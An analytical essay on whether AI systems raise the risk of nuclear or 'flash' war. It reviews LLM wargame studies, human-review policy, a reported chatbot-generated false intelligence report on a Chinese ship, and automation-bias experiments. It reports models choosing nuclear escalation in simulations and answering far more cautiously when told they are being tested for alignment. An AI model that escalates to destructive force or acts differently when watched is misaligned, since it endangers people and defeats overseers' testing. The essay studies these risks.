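On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides chose at the same time. They had 30 options, adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. These ranged from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000 but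 showed the models only the descriptions. Any nuclear option, even a signal, carried a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that moved the action one to three rungs up the ladder.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached a strategic nuclear threat or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
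| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Opponent's actual move minus the forecast, on average | −6 | −55 | +43 |

In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use (a value of 450 or higher). This figure has attracted a lot of attention but is easy to misread. Two of the options above 450 are only threats, and the count appears to include accidents, which happened in 86 percent of the games. The figure is also a share of games, not of choices, and games lasted nearly 16 turns on average. Payne lists 28 choices at 450 or above that were followed by another turn, out of roughly 650 choices. Even if both sides had gone that high on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, or about 11 percent.

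All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and an accident raised it to all-out war.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a deadline. Without one, the highest rung it reached was typically 175, which meant moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline, its typical peak was 900, it reached 450 or more in every game, and it won six of eight. Payne warns that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, crises involve time pressure, and a developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the games without deadlines would have thought it very cautious.

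The forecasts test premise 3 more directly than the choice of weapons does, because they show how each model judged its rival. Gemini overestimated how aggressive its opponents would be, GPT-5.2 underestimated it, and Claude had almost no bias. So training on a lot of writing about war did not give these models a shared tendency to expect the worst.

Some of the most damaging mistakes were missed warnings. In one game, GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, and an accident turned them into all-out war. Gemini, its opponent, had forecast a conventional offensive. In another game, Gemini noticed that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real attack, but it still forecast only a threat. Both forecasts matched GPT-5.2's past behavior. A system trained on peacetime data could miss an attack in much the same way.

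### How the game scored restraint

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. Payne calls this pattern "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming".

The scoring helps explain this. After each turn, the side that had chosen the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. A side that conceded would therefore lose ground unless its opponent conceded even more. Players also had a reason to use nuclear weapons, because threats of a strategic attack had only a limited effect on territory until one side had reached the level of tactical nuclear use, and their full effect afterward.

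The briefings also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, they told each leader that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear strike and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, backing down would cause allies to defect. The rules tracked territory and military losses, but not civilian deaths.

None of this forced the models to escalate. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the scenario about allies, under the same scoring, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

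### Three explanations for the escalation

Payne mainly attributes the escalation to the models themselves. The game between GPT-5.2 and its copy is part of the evidence, because Claude and Gemini threatened cities within 16 turns of the same scenario. Payne suspects that RLHF restrained GPT-5.2, but only until it faced certain defeat.

Other experiments also show large differences between models. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked models to rate from 0 to 100 whether they would order an invasion. GPT-4o averaged 2.1, and the smaller GPT-4o mini about 35. The same company trained both, presumably on overlapping texts, so the texts alone are unlikely to explain the gap.

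Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, nevertheless attribute the problem mainly to the texts. They argue that the classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or live with defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and voice their doubts in private meetings that models can't be trained on. Panda and Reddie offer this as a plausible explanation and did not test it. Their explanation is also narrower than the claim that people write too much about war in general.

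Touchent's experiment comes closest to testing this. Nine models advised the only nuclear-armed country in a board game on its final move, and the rules guaranteed that a nuclear strike would win. In one version, the country was already certain to win without a strike. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended one in 40 percent of runs in English, but never in Japanese. Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. The model recommended a strike in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 percent in Japanese.

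The rules were the same each time, so they cannot explain the difference. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons gives more attention to their victims, but could not inspect the training data to check. The effect appeared in only four of the nine models. The other five launched in at least two-thirds of runs in every language and every version of the game.

CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, which covers 400 scenarios, found that some models lean towards escalation in a crisis but all of them strongly prefer cooperation on other questions. This suggests that the models did not simply learn a general preference for conflict from their training text. They also recommended escalation more often to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. A later study of nuclear decisions, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* by Jensen, Reynolds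 and colleagues (2026), found almost the reverse for the United States. Averaged across eight models, 31 percent of answers recommended nuclear threats or use when the model advised North Korea, compared with 10 percent when it advised the United States, the lowest figure for any country.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the rules of a wargame lead AI players to escalate. They work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, and they had expected their own wargame to confirm the earlier results. In it, two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, faced a crisis over an old border dispute. The AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely. They avoided war, though there were some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided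 war, this time without demonstrations. When they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear.

They ran each version only a few times, so they don't claim to have settled the matter. But a larger experiment also shows that rules have a strong effect. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models play 320 short games in which each player could attack or do nothing. A player did best by attacking while the other did nothing, and worst by doing nothing while the other attacked.

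| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players | 81% |
| Two players who know the game lasts ten turns | 100% |
| Two players who can send messages | 42.5% |

Game theorists would expect the third result. On the last turn a player gains nothing from restraint, because the other side has no later turn in which to reward it. Both players can see this in advance, so restraint on the ninth turn is pointless too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, back to the first. This may also partly explain why GPT-5.2 changed so much when Payne's games had deadlines.

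Jensen and colleagues gave models 76 written crises instead of a game, with no territory to win, and asked for one recommendation from a list of five. ERNIE 4.5 chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use least often, in 8 percent of its answers, and GLM-4.7 most often, in 23 percent. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, including GPT-5.2, which had reached the level of nuclear use in all of Payne's games with a deadline.

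The evidence suggests that the explanations are compatible. How strongly a model responds depends on its training, while the rules and goals determine whether escalation is advantageous. In Touchent's game, a nuclear strike always won. Mistral Large 3 launched one every time, but Claude Opus 4.6, asked in English, did so in 90 percent of the runs in which its country was losing and in none when it was level or ahead.

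### An experiment to separate them

League and Dawson propose keeping the model and scenario fixed while varying both whether the players set their own goals and whether they choose moves from a menu or describe them freely. They think a few hundred runs would be enough. Existing results give some indication of what three of the four combinations would show, though those results come from different models and scenarios.

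| | Players set their own goals | The game sets the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Moves described freely | League and Dawson: the players avoided war | League and Dawson: nuclear use |
| Moves chosen from a menu | Not yet tried | Payne: nuclear use in most games |

If the players escalate only when the game sets the goal, the earlier studies mostly measured the effects of their own rules. If they escalate in all four combinations, the cause is more likely to be in the model. But the experiment could not then distinguish Payne's explanation from Panda and Reddie's, because the training texts stay the same when only one model is tested. Researchers would have to compare models trained on different texts, or at least compare languages, as Touchent did.

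Blaming the rules would be less reassuring than it sounds, because governments in a crisis very commonly want to settle the dispute on their own terms. An official who typed that goal into a decision-support system would recreate League and Dawson's third game. We would then need to know whether human advisers given the same instruction would stop short of nuclear weapons, but neither their experiment nor Payne's included any. League and Dawson want to compare AI players with human ones, and Jensen and colleagues recommend collecting experts' answers to their scenarios.

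Models may also behave differently in such tests when they can tell they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war. The average score was 20.7 out of 100. Adding one sentence that told the models they were being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average to 7.3. Every model's score fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's dropped from 27 to almost zero.

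The sentence also changed what the answers depended on. The probability of success mattered most for 17 of the 20 models without it, while civilian deaths mattered most for 12 with it. A government that openly tests a model for caution may therefore buy one that is less cautious in use than it was in the test. And if advice depends mainly on the odds of success, any system that overestimates those odds will make the advice more warlike.

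### Reciting and reasoning

League and Dawson also noticed that their AI players sometimes repeated history. In a set of Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. They connect this with research from MIT and Boston University, which found that language models do worse on familiar tasks when the usual assumptions change. A model that is reciting gives the answer that normally goes with that kind of situation instead of reasoning from the facts it has been given.

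For premise 3, reciting would be a serious fault. A new crisis may resemble a famous one in its setting but differ in details that matter, such as whether a leader can retreat without humiliation. A model that recites would still base its advice on the famous case. The advice need not be warlike, since a model reciting the Cuban missile crisis might recommend a blockade and secret talks, but it would be right for the new crisis only by luck.

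Payne defends the experiment by pointing out that the models weren't simply reciting the Cold War, which the scenarios resembled. If they had been, they would have managed the crises carefully and never used a nuclear weapon. But they could still have been repeating books by strategists, who have written at length about how a country might use nuclear weapons.

To find out when a model is reciting history, League and Dawson suggest starting with a scenario that matches the historical record exactly, then changing it step by step until the model departs from that record. They expect a model with detailed information about the state of the game to be more likely to respond in a new way. Nobody has yet run this test, which would show governments how much a crisis can differ from past ones before a model stops repeating history.

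### Models facing new problems

In 2026 language models solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before, so they cannot have been reproducing answers from their training data. Scharre's 2025 claim that AI systems are effectively blind outside their training data is therefore no longer credible as a general statement about language models.

Unlike a crisis, a new mathematical problem follows the same rules as old ones, and a program can check a finished proof, so a system can fail many times and keep the one attempt that works. In a crisis, nobody can check a judgement about a rival's intentions before acting on it, and a government may get only one attempt. The proofs show that models can find new ideas, but they are much weaker evidence that a model's first answer about an unfamiliar situation will be right.

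Consistency matters more in that setting, and models have often been inconsistent on questions about war. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found that all five models it tested gave inconsistent advice when they could answer in their own words. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Their models were older than the best models of late 2026, and some of the scenarios may have had several defensible answers. But an official who asks only once would have no reason to suspect that the model might answer differently the next time.

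## The reply that people make the final decision

Inconsistent advice does little harm if the official who receives it has other ways to judge a crisis. People who make the usual reply to the argument from rare events assume that officials will have them. They accept that a machine may be wrong and reject premise 5, the claim that people will not correct the error in time. But a person needs some information that did not come from the machine to correct its mistake, and a promise that people will make the final decision does not guarantee that they will have it.

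### Why leaders might catch the mistake

Leaders rarely learn about a crisis from one program. A president who reads that a rival is about to attack can question the intelligence chiefs, ask allies what they have seen or telephone the rival. Some of these people know things that no database contains, such as what a foreign minister let slip in private. Petrov and the officers at NORAD used outside knowledge like this to reject false alarms.

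Leaders also know how much harm a mistake would do, so they would want to be nearly certain of an attack before launching missiles. A system could greatly exaggerate the chance of an attack and still give an estimate well below near certainty.

Most decisions in a crisis can wait, too, except in the half hour before a missile lands. Governments take days to mobilize an army or move a fleet, and a country with well-hidden missile submarines can retaliate even after a surprise attack. Waiting also tends to expose a false alarm, because the expected damage never occurs.

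Leaders also have reason to be suspicious of AI systems, because none has been tested in a war between nuclear powers. They can see why that might matter without studying statistics.

All this makes it hard to believe that a president would start a nuclear war based only on a computer's output. But the reply is weaker for the smaller steps through which a crisis usually grows. A leader who wants near certainty before launching missiles may accept much weaker evidence before raising an alert level or stopping a ship.

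Suspicion can also fade. Price and colleagues give an example from finance. The investment company Man Group at first quarantined a learned trading system because its engineers could not explain its trades. It began using the system widely after test runs made steady profits, although nobody could yet explain all its decisions. By 2017 AI helped manage more than $12 billion of the company's funds. A government could come to trust a warning system in the same way during years of peace.

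### Approving a strike, deciding on war and judging a threat

"People make the final decision" can mean that a person approves each strike, that a person decides whether to go to war, or that a person judges the threat independently of the machine. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans would always decide what to shoot and when is about approving strikes. Some weapons already in service don't fit it. Price and colleagues describe the US Navy's Mk 48 torpedo. A submarine's crew decides to launch it and carefully sets its search area to avoid other vessels, but if the torpedo detects a different vessel inside that area, it will home in on that vessel and destroy it without further human approval. Even where a person approves every shot, the approval covers a narrow question. An officer who confirms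 that a satellite image shows a missile launcher has not judged whether destroying it will widen the war.

Political leaders decide whether to go to war, and no government has announced that it wants to give up that decision. If leaders on both sides always kept it, a flash war in the narrow sense, where machines act before anyone can refuse, could hardly happen. But countries can end up fighting without anyone choosing war. A commander may approve a boarding or a warning shot as a limited operation, and the other side may shoot back.

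The reply depends most on the claim about independent judgement. A leader could approve every strike and personally decide to go to war while knowing nothing about the enemy except what a machine had reported. If the report was wrong, the leader would have no way to tell, despite having full control of the decision.

Officials promise that a person will approve or decide, and critics answer that people will believe the machine's output, whatever it is. Both can be right, because a person can make the final decision and still defer to the machine, but much of the public argument treats the two claims as incompatible.

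### What governments have promised

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the best-known commitment when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's account, they affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking it. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either country could let software run its early-warning network, recommend a nuclear strike or start a conventional attack without contradicting it.

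The Biden administration had made a broader promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US nuclear policy. It committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and assessments that reach the president. But a person in the loop can still pass on a machine's conclusion unchanged.

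For other weapons, the main US text is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It aims to make failures that lead to unintended attacks less likely and less harmful. It calls for "appropriate levels" of human judgement over the use of force, but deliberately does not require someone to approve each shot, because a ship's guns could not stop a salvo of missiles if a sailor had to approve every burst. Price and colleagues also criticized the 2012 version for exempting autonomous cyber systems, even those designed to cause physical damage. This is a large gap, because Scharre thought a flash war was most plausible in cyberspace.

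| Text | Approving each strike | Deciding on war | Judging the threat independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Nuclear strikes only | Nuclear use only | Not covered |
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Nuclear strikes only | Nuclear use only | A person must take part, but may rely on the machine |
| Directive 3000.09, 2012 and 2023 | "Appropriate" human judgement | Not covered | Not covered |

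Developments in 2026 have mostly concerned how fast the armed forces adopt AI. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a memo announcing the Pentagon's January strategy, which promised to put leading AI models "directly in the hands" of three million military and civilian staff. According to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*, more than 1.3 million of them used the department's GenAI.mil service within five months. Congress has taken only a small step towards caution, using its defence authorization act for 2026 to set up a team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models.

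### Advice falls outside the rules on weapons

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that the Pentagon's rules leave out the software that now matters most. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that select or attack targets with some autonomy, but not systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank a commander's options. In their view, officials have paid little attention to these systems because they assume that advice leaves human judgement intact. But the software has already selected the evidence and options that the commander considers.

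They illustrate this with an imagined strike. A system combines intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, and an analyst picks one. The target then prepares to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only nearby aircraft. The system proposes a bomb with a larger blast radius and gives a new estimate of the harm to civilians. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer weigh that harm against the chance that the target will escape.

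All three people in this seemingly careful review are using the same estimate, which came from the system whose proposal they are reviewing. If the estimate is too low because the system has mistaken a block of flats for a warehouse, the lawyer may apply the law correctly to false information about the building.

The present rules have a reasonable defence. Maps, spreadsheets and junior officers also shape what a commander sees, and no directive on autonomous weapons covers them. A rule covering all software that informs a decision might be too vague to enforce. The laws of war already bind the people who order an attack, whatever software they use.

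Rosen and Anderson-Samways would add decision-support systems to the directive. They want one named person to be accountable for each attack that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations to use lethal force. They also want operators to review every such target at each stage, and systems to keep a readable record of their reasoning. The record would help if it led reviewers to the original photograph or intercept, because a fuller explanation alone would still leave them relying on the system's account.

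Proper review also needs staff. Suppose an independent check of one target takes half an hour. Checking 1,000 targets, about as many as US forces struck on the first day of the war with Iran, would take 500 hours, or a day's work for 63 people on eight-hour shifts. A large military could easily spare that many people. But armed forces buy systems such as Maven partly to do the same work with far fewer people, so the checkers' jobs may be among the first they cut.

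### How much an independent check is worth

Suppose a system makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 assessments. A person reviews each assessment and misses some share of the errors. The rate at which dangerous errors get through is:

errors that get through = system's error rate × share the reviewer misses

If 1 assessment in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, a human reviewer with other sources might miss 1 error in 20 and let through 1 dangerous error in every 20,000 assessments. A reviewer who sees only the machine's output might miss half the errors and let through 1 in every 2,000 assessments. At ten assessments a day, a dangerous error would get through about every five and a half years in the first case and every 200 days in the second, even though a person reviews every assessment in both.

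| Who reviews the assessment | Errors missed | Dangerous errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | All | 1 in 1,000 |
| One person with other sources | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20,000 |
| One person with only the machine's account | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Three people, each with separate sources | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 8 million |
| Three people with only the machine's account, all misled by the same errors | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |

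The last two rows show why adding more signatures may achieve nothing. Three reviewers protect against error much better than one if they use separate sources, but if they read the same misleading summary, they may all be misled, like the three headquarters that received the same false warning of an attack from NORAD's computers in 1979.

These figures are invented, and real reviewers fall somewhere between the extremes. Experiments are needed to measure how often people miss a machine's mistakes. But a low average miss rate can hide a much higher rate in a crisis. Suppose reviewers have other sources for nine assessments in ten and only the machine's account for the tenth. At the rates above, they miss 9.5 percent of errors overall, but more than half of the errors they miss are in the assessments with no other source. Other sources are likely to be scarce in a fast-moving crisis.

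The machine may also be worse in a crisis. If its error rate rises to 1 in 100 just as the reviewer loses other sources and starts missing half of the errors, 1 assessment in 200 will be dangerously wrong and get through, which is 100 times the rate in the good case. The machine and the reviewer each account for a factor of ten, so improving the software alone would not restore the original level of safety.

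A fair comparison is with analysts working without the machine. If they made a dangerous error in 1 of every 500 assessments, the machine with a poor reviewer would make a quarter as many such errors in ordinary times, at 1 in 2,000. In the crisis, at 1 in 200, it would make two and a half times as many, assuming that the analysts did no worse under pressure.

Unaided people do make terrible mistakes. During the war with Iran, a US missile strike on an elementary school killed more than 150 people, and critics suspected that AI was to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources, including former military officials, who blamed the people who study satellite photographs and build target lists. According to these sources, those people had missed subtle changes that AI would probably have recognized. If they are right, AI could have provided an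 independent check. People and AI can catch each other's mistakes, provided that each reaches a conclusion before seeing the other's.

### The fictional war that leaders approve

Price and colleagues' fictional war of May 2024 shows how people could approve every use of force and still fail to stop a disaster. Apart from China's automatic preparations, leaders authorize every major step, including the nuclear exchange. Both governments would have kept the promise that Biden and Xi later made in Lima, to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

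The leaders have understandable reasons to trust their systems. Earlier versions were highly reliable at identifying signs of what adversaries would do, and in 2023 Israel followed one system's recommendation and defeated an impending Syrian attack. The United States puts its newest system into service in January 2024, before testers have finished with it. Senior officials accept the risk because the software cannot release a lethal weapon and a person will receive every recommendation. The human in the loop is supposed to protect against an unreliable system, but here officials use that safeguard to justify deploying a system before anybody knows how reliable it is.

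Once the crisis begins, the Americans talk it over, as people who make this reply recommend. By 5 a.m., commanders in the Pacific, the Pentagon and the White House are discussing how to respond. At 5:05 the Chinese system alerts its own leaders to the extra communications between those places, so the Americans' careful deliberation itself becomes a warning sign to China.

Leaders have less and less time to decide. American leaders take 28 minutes from their system's first alert to order the show of force, and Chinese leaders take five to answer it with a strike. Seven seconds later, the American system warns that missiles will hit the Philippines in 73 seconds, and it recommends a limited nuclear strike. It forecasts that China will respond in kind but will not attack the US homeland. American leaders follow the recommendation, China responds as forecast, and millions of people die.

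The plot does make things hard for the leaders. Nobody telephones the other side, though an ordinary diplomat might have suggested it. Price and colleagues acknowledge that the war would probably not have happened if each system had recommended contacting the adversary. They suggest building automatic delays into such exchanges, and an international agreement that might forbid these systems even to recommend a strategic attack. Unlike the Biden–Xi statement, such a ban would directly address advice. But it would not have stopped the first American decision, because the system had recommended only a higher state of readiness.

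### The false report about a Chinese ship

A real case became public on 18 September 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, CNN) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

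Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells CNN's account of how this happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence that the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii had supplied on the ship's cargo manifest. CNN's sources did not make clear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or one made for the government. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff" with cosmetic changes.

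The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. It then misidentified the material on board. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent it out.

The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board it and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They found that the analyst had prepared it with an AI chatbot, which had got the cargo wrong. They called the operation off, according to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

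CNN relied on four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Other outlets repeated the account without confirming it. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. It is not publicly known who ordered the late check, what made them suspicious, or what anyone had checked before the report spread. TechRadar adds that the analyst may not have known the chatbot's answer was wrong.

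The claim that the mistake nearly started a war is one person's judgement, and there is some reason to doubt it. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. The intelligence was wrong, though no chatbot was involved. China protested angrily, but there was no fighting. But China had agreed to that search, whereas in 2026 armed Americans were about to board a Chinese ship in the middle of a war. If the crew had resisted or a Chinese warship had been nearby, people could have died before either government understood the mistake.

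### What the ship incident shows about human review

The incident supports the reply in an important respect, because people had time to look again, found the error, and stopped. Ships move slowly enough for people to react, as Scharre had argued. No machine was about to fire, and none could have ordered the boarding.

But the check came very late. By then, the analyst had accepted the chatbot's answer, and others had trusted the report enough to plan a boarding and send up aircraft. Formally, people made these decisions, but for much of the process they seem to have been relying on the same wrong answer, as in the table's last row.

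The second use of AI probably made matters worse. Military decision-makers are used to trusting reports in the standard format, which suggests that an analyst has weighed the sources. Here, readers couldn't tell from the format that a chatbot had done much of that work. Leaders may well have good reason to distrust a machine in an unfamiliar crisis, but their distrust can't protect them if they don't know a machine was involved. A label at the top of the report disclosing the chatbot's role might have prompted the check days earlier.

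A single success is also weak evidence that the review works well. A process that catches 95 percent of errors is only about twice as likely to have caught this one as a process that catches half of them. Errors that nobody catches may never become public. One of CNN's sources said that this was not an isolated case of AI producing false information.

US officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under inconsistent instructions. No single set of rules defines how staff must verify AI-generated information before anyone acts on it. Extending Directive 3000.09 as Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose might not have helped. The analyst had asked the chatbot about a cargo manifest, and a rule about choosing targets or recommending force could easily have missed that use. A rule that applied to any AI-assisted intelligence report would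 have been more useful.

The incident is much weaker evidence for the argument from rare events. The chatbot invented a threat by misidentifying some cargo, a kind of mistake that language models also make about court cases and medicines. It did not underrate the risk of a war because its training data contained too few of them, and a model trained on many more wars could have made the same mistake. The case supports premise 4, since the error made the use of force more likely, and partly supports premise 5, but it is not evidence for or against the claims about training data.

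## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's mistakes

The miss rates in the previous section's examples were made up. Researchers have begun to measure real ones by giving people a military task, offering them advice that is sometimes wrong, and recording who follows it. The results support the reply more than many critics of military AI expected, but the tasks are very different from a decision about war.

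### Two ways to rely on a machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on the machine's wrong advice. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's output even when it is more accurate than human judgment.

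If a system underestimates the risk of war because it was trained on so few wars, the most obvious danger is an error of omission. A rival prepares to attack, the system gives no warning, and officers who might have noticed the signs themselves don't look for them. But an underestimate can also cause an error of commission. A government might go ahead with an exercise near a rival's border because its software wrongly rated it safe. Acting on a false report of a threat, as the US military almost did with the Chinese ship, is also an error of commission.

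Errors of commission seem more likely than errors of omission to start a flash war, because they lead someone to take an action the other side can see. The main military experiments have measured only errors of commission. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not detect omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. We therefore have no comparable evidence about omission, the mistake that a shortage of wars in the data would most directly cause.

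### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, which had 9,000 participants in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, judging by the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft, with 10 seconds or less for each. In the last five rounds, one of the identifying features was completely hidden.

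After most answers, the participant received a recommendation from a supposed team member. The instructions described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the participant could then keep the first answer or switch.

People switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate varied with how much they knew about AI and how often they had used it. It was about 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with a moderate background, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that beginners are overconfident because they know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognize its limits. If they are right, armed forces that give AI tools to large numbers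 of people with little training may be creating the users most likely to defer to those tools.

The differences are modest, though, and few participants scored at the top of the scale. Only 25 of 9,016 answered both AI knowledge questions completely correctly.

Switching also isn't necessarily a sign of bias, because a person who is more or less guessing has good reason to take advice. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, close to the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. People who had done well in practice relied on the AI less. Those with a perfect score switched 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who had got every round wrong.

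### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched after advice from an AI or a person | 14% | 23% |
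| Switched to the wrong answer when the AI's advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide, and it adjusts for differences such as age and practice score. Kahn and colleagues also give lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, which include rounds with correct advice in the total. In their text, they report overall switching of 6.5 and 11.6 percent, which doesn't match their tables. The cadets switched much less often in both sets of figures.

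The cadets knew more about AI than the public did. They were more enthusiastic about its benefits but also more worried about its dangers. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public leaned the other way. West Point teaches all its students about working with AI, so training may explain the result. But the academy also selects its students, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference. Fewer than half of the cadets they invited took part, and the finding rests on 20 occasions when a cadet followed wrong advice. Horowitz said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

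The cadets' trust in tested systems could mislead them in a crisis. They switched almost twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been through extensive testing (8.5 percent, against 4.6 percent for an adviser still in testing), whereas the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-judged trust, which it normally would be, but in the experiment the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other. Similarly, a warning system could deservedly earn a good reputation through years of peacetime tests, and officers trained to respect test results would then trust it in a crisis, even though those tests are poor evidence of how it would perform in one.

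Kahn and colleagues also conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. By their count, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public did so in 45.1 percent. These figures are hard to interpret. Only about half the advice was correct, so they would mean people turned down roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count may include people who kept their first answer because the advice agreed with it. Kahn and colleagues caution that someone who doesn't switch may be confident rather than distrustful of the machine.

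### How many of the errors got through

The rate of switching to a wrong answer understates how many of the machine's errors went uncorrected. Because there were only two possible answers, a participant whose first answer was wrong already agreed with the machine's wrong advice and had no reason to switch. Such participants don't count as biased, even though they also left the machine's error uncorrected.

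If cadets' first answers were wrong 23 percent of the time, as in the practice rounds, and wrong advice misled them in another 8 percent of cases, they missed about 31 percent of the machine's errors. The same rough estimate for the public is 48 plus 18, or about 66 percent. The true figures are probably higher, because the practice rounds had no time limit and nothing hid the aircraft.

If a system is wrong once in 1,000 assessments, cadets would let an error through about once in 3,200 assessments and the public once in 1,500. Both groups are closer to the invented reviewer who missed half the errors than to the one who missed 1 in 20. Professionals with more than ten seconds to decide should do much better.

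The cadets let through about 35 percentage points fewer errors than the other group. About 25 of those points came from their more accurate first answers, which reflect greater skill at recognizing aircraft rather than resistance to bad advice. This supports the view that a human check is most useful when the person can judge the case without the machine. The advantage may be smaller in practice, because the wrong advice in the experiment came at random, while a real machine will often fail on cases that people also find hard.

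### Israeli personnel and a rebuilt targeting system

Serving military personnel may be even more sceptical. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published online in July, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The experiments used a close replica of an AI system that supports real targeting decisions. The paper reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Schneier's August post, *AI for Military Support* (2026), points to the same paper, so it is not separate evidence.

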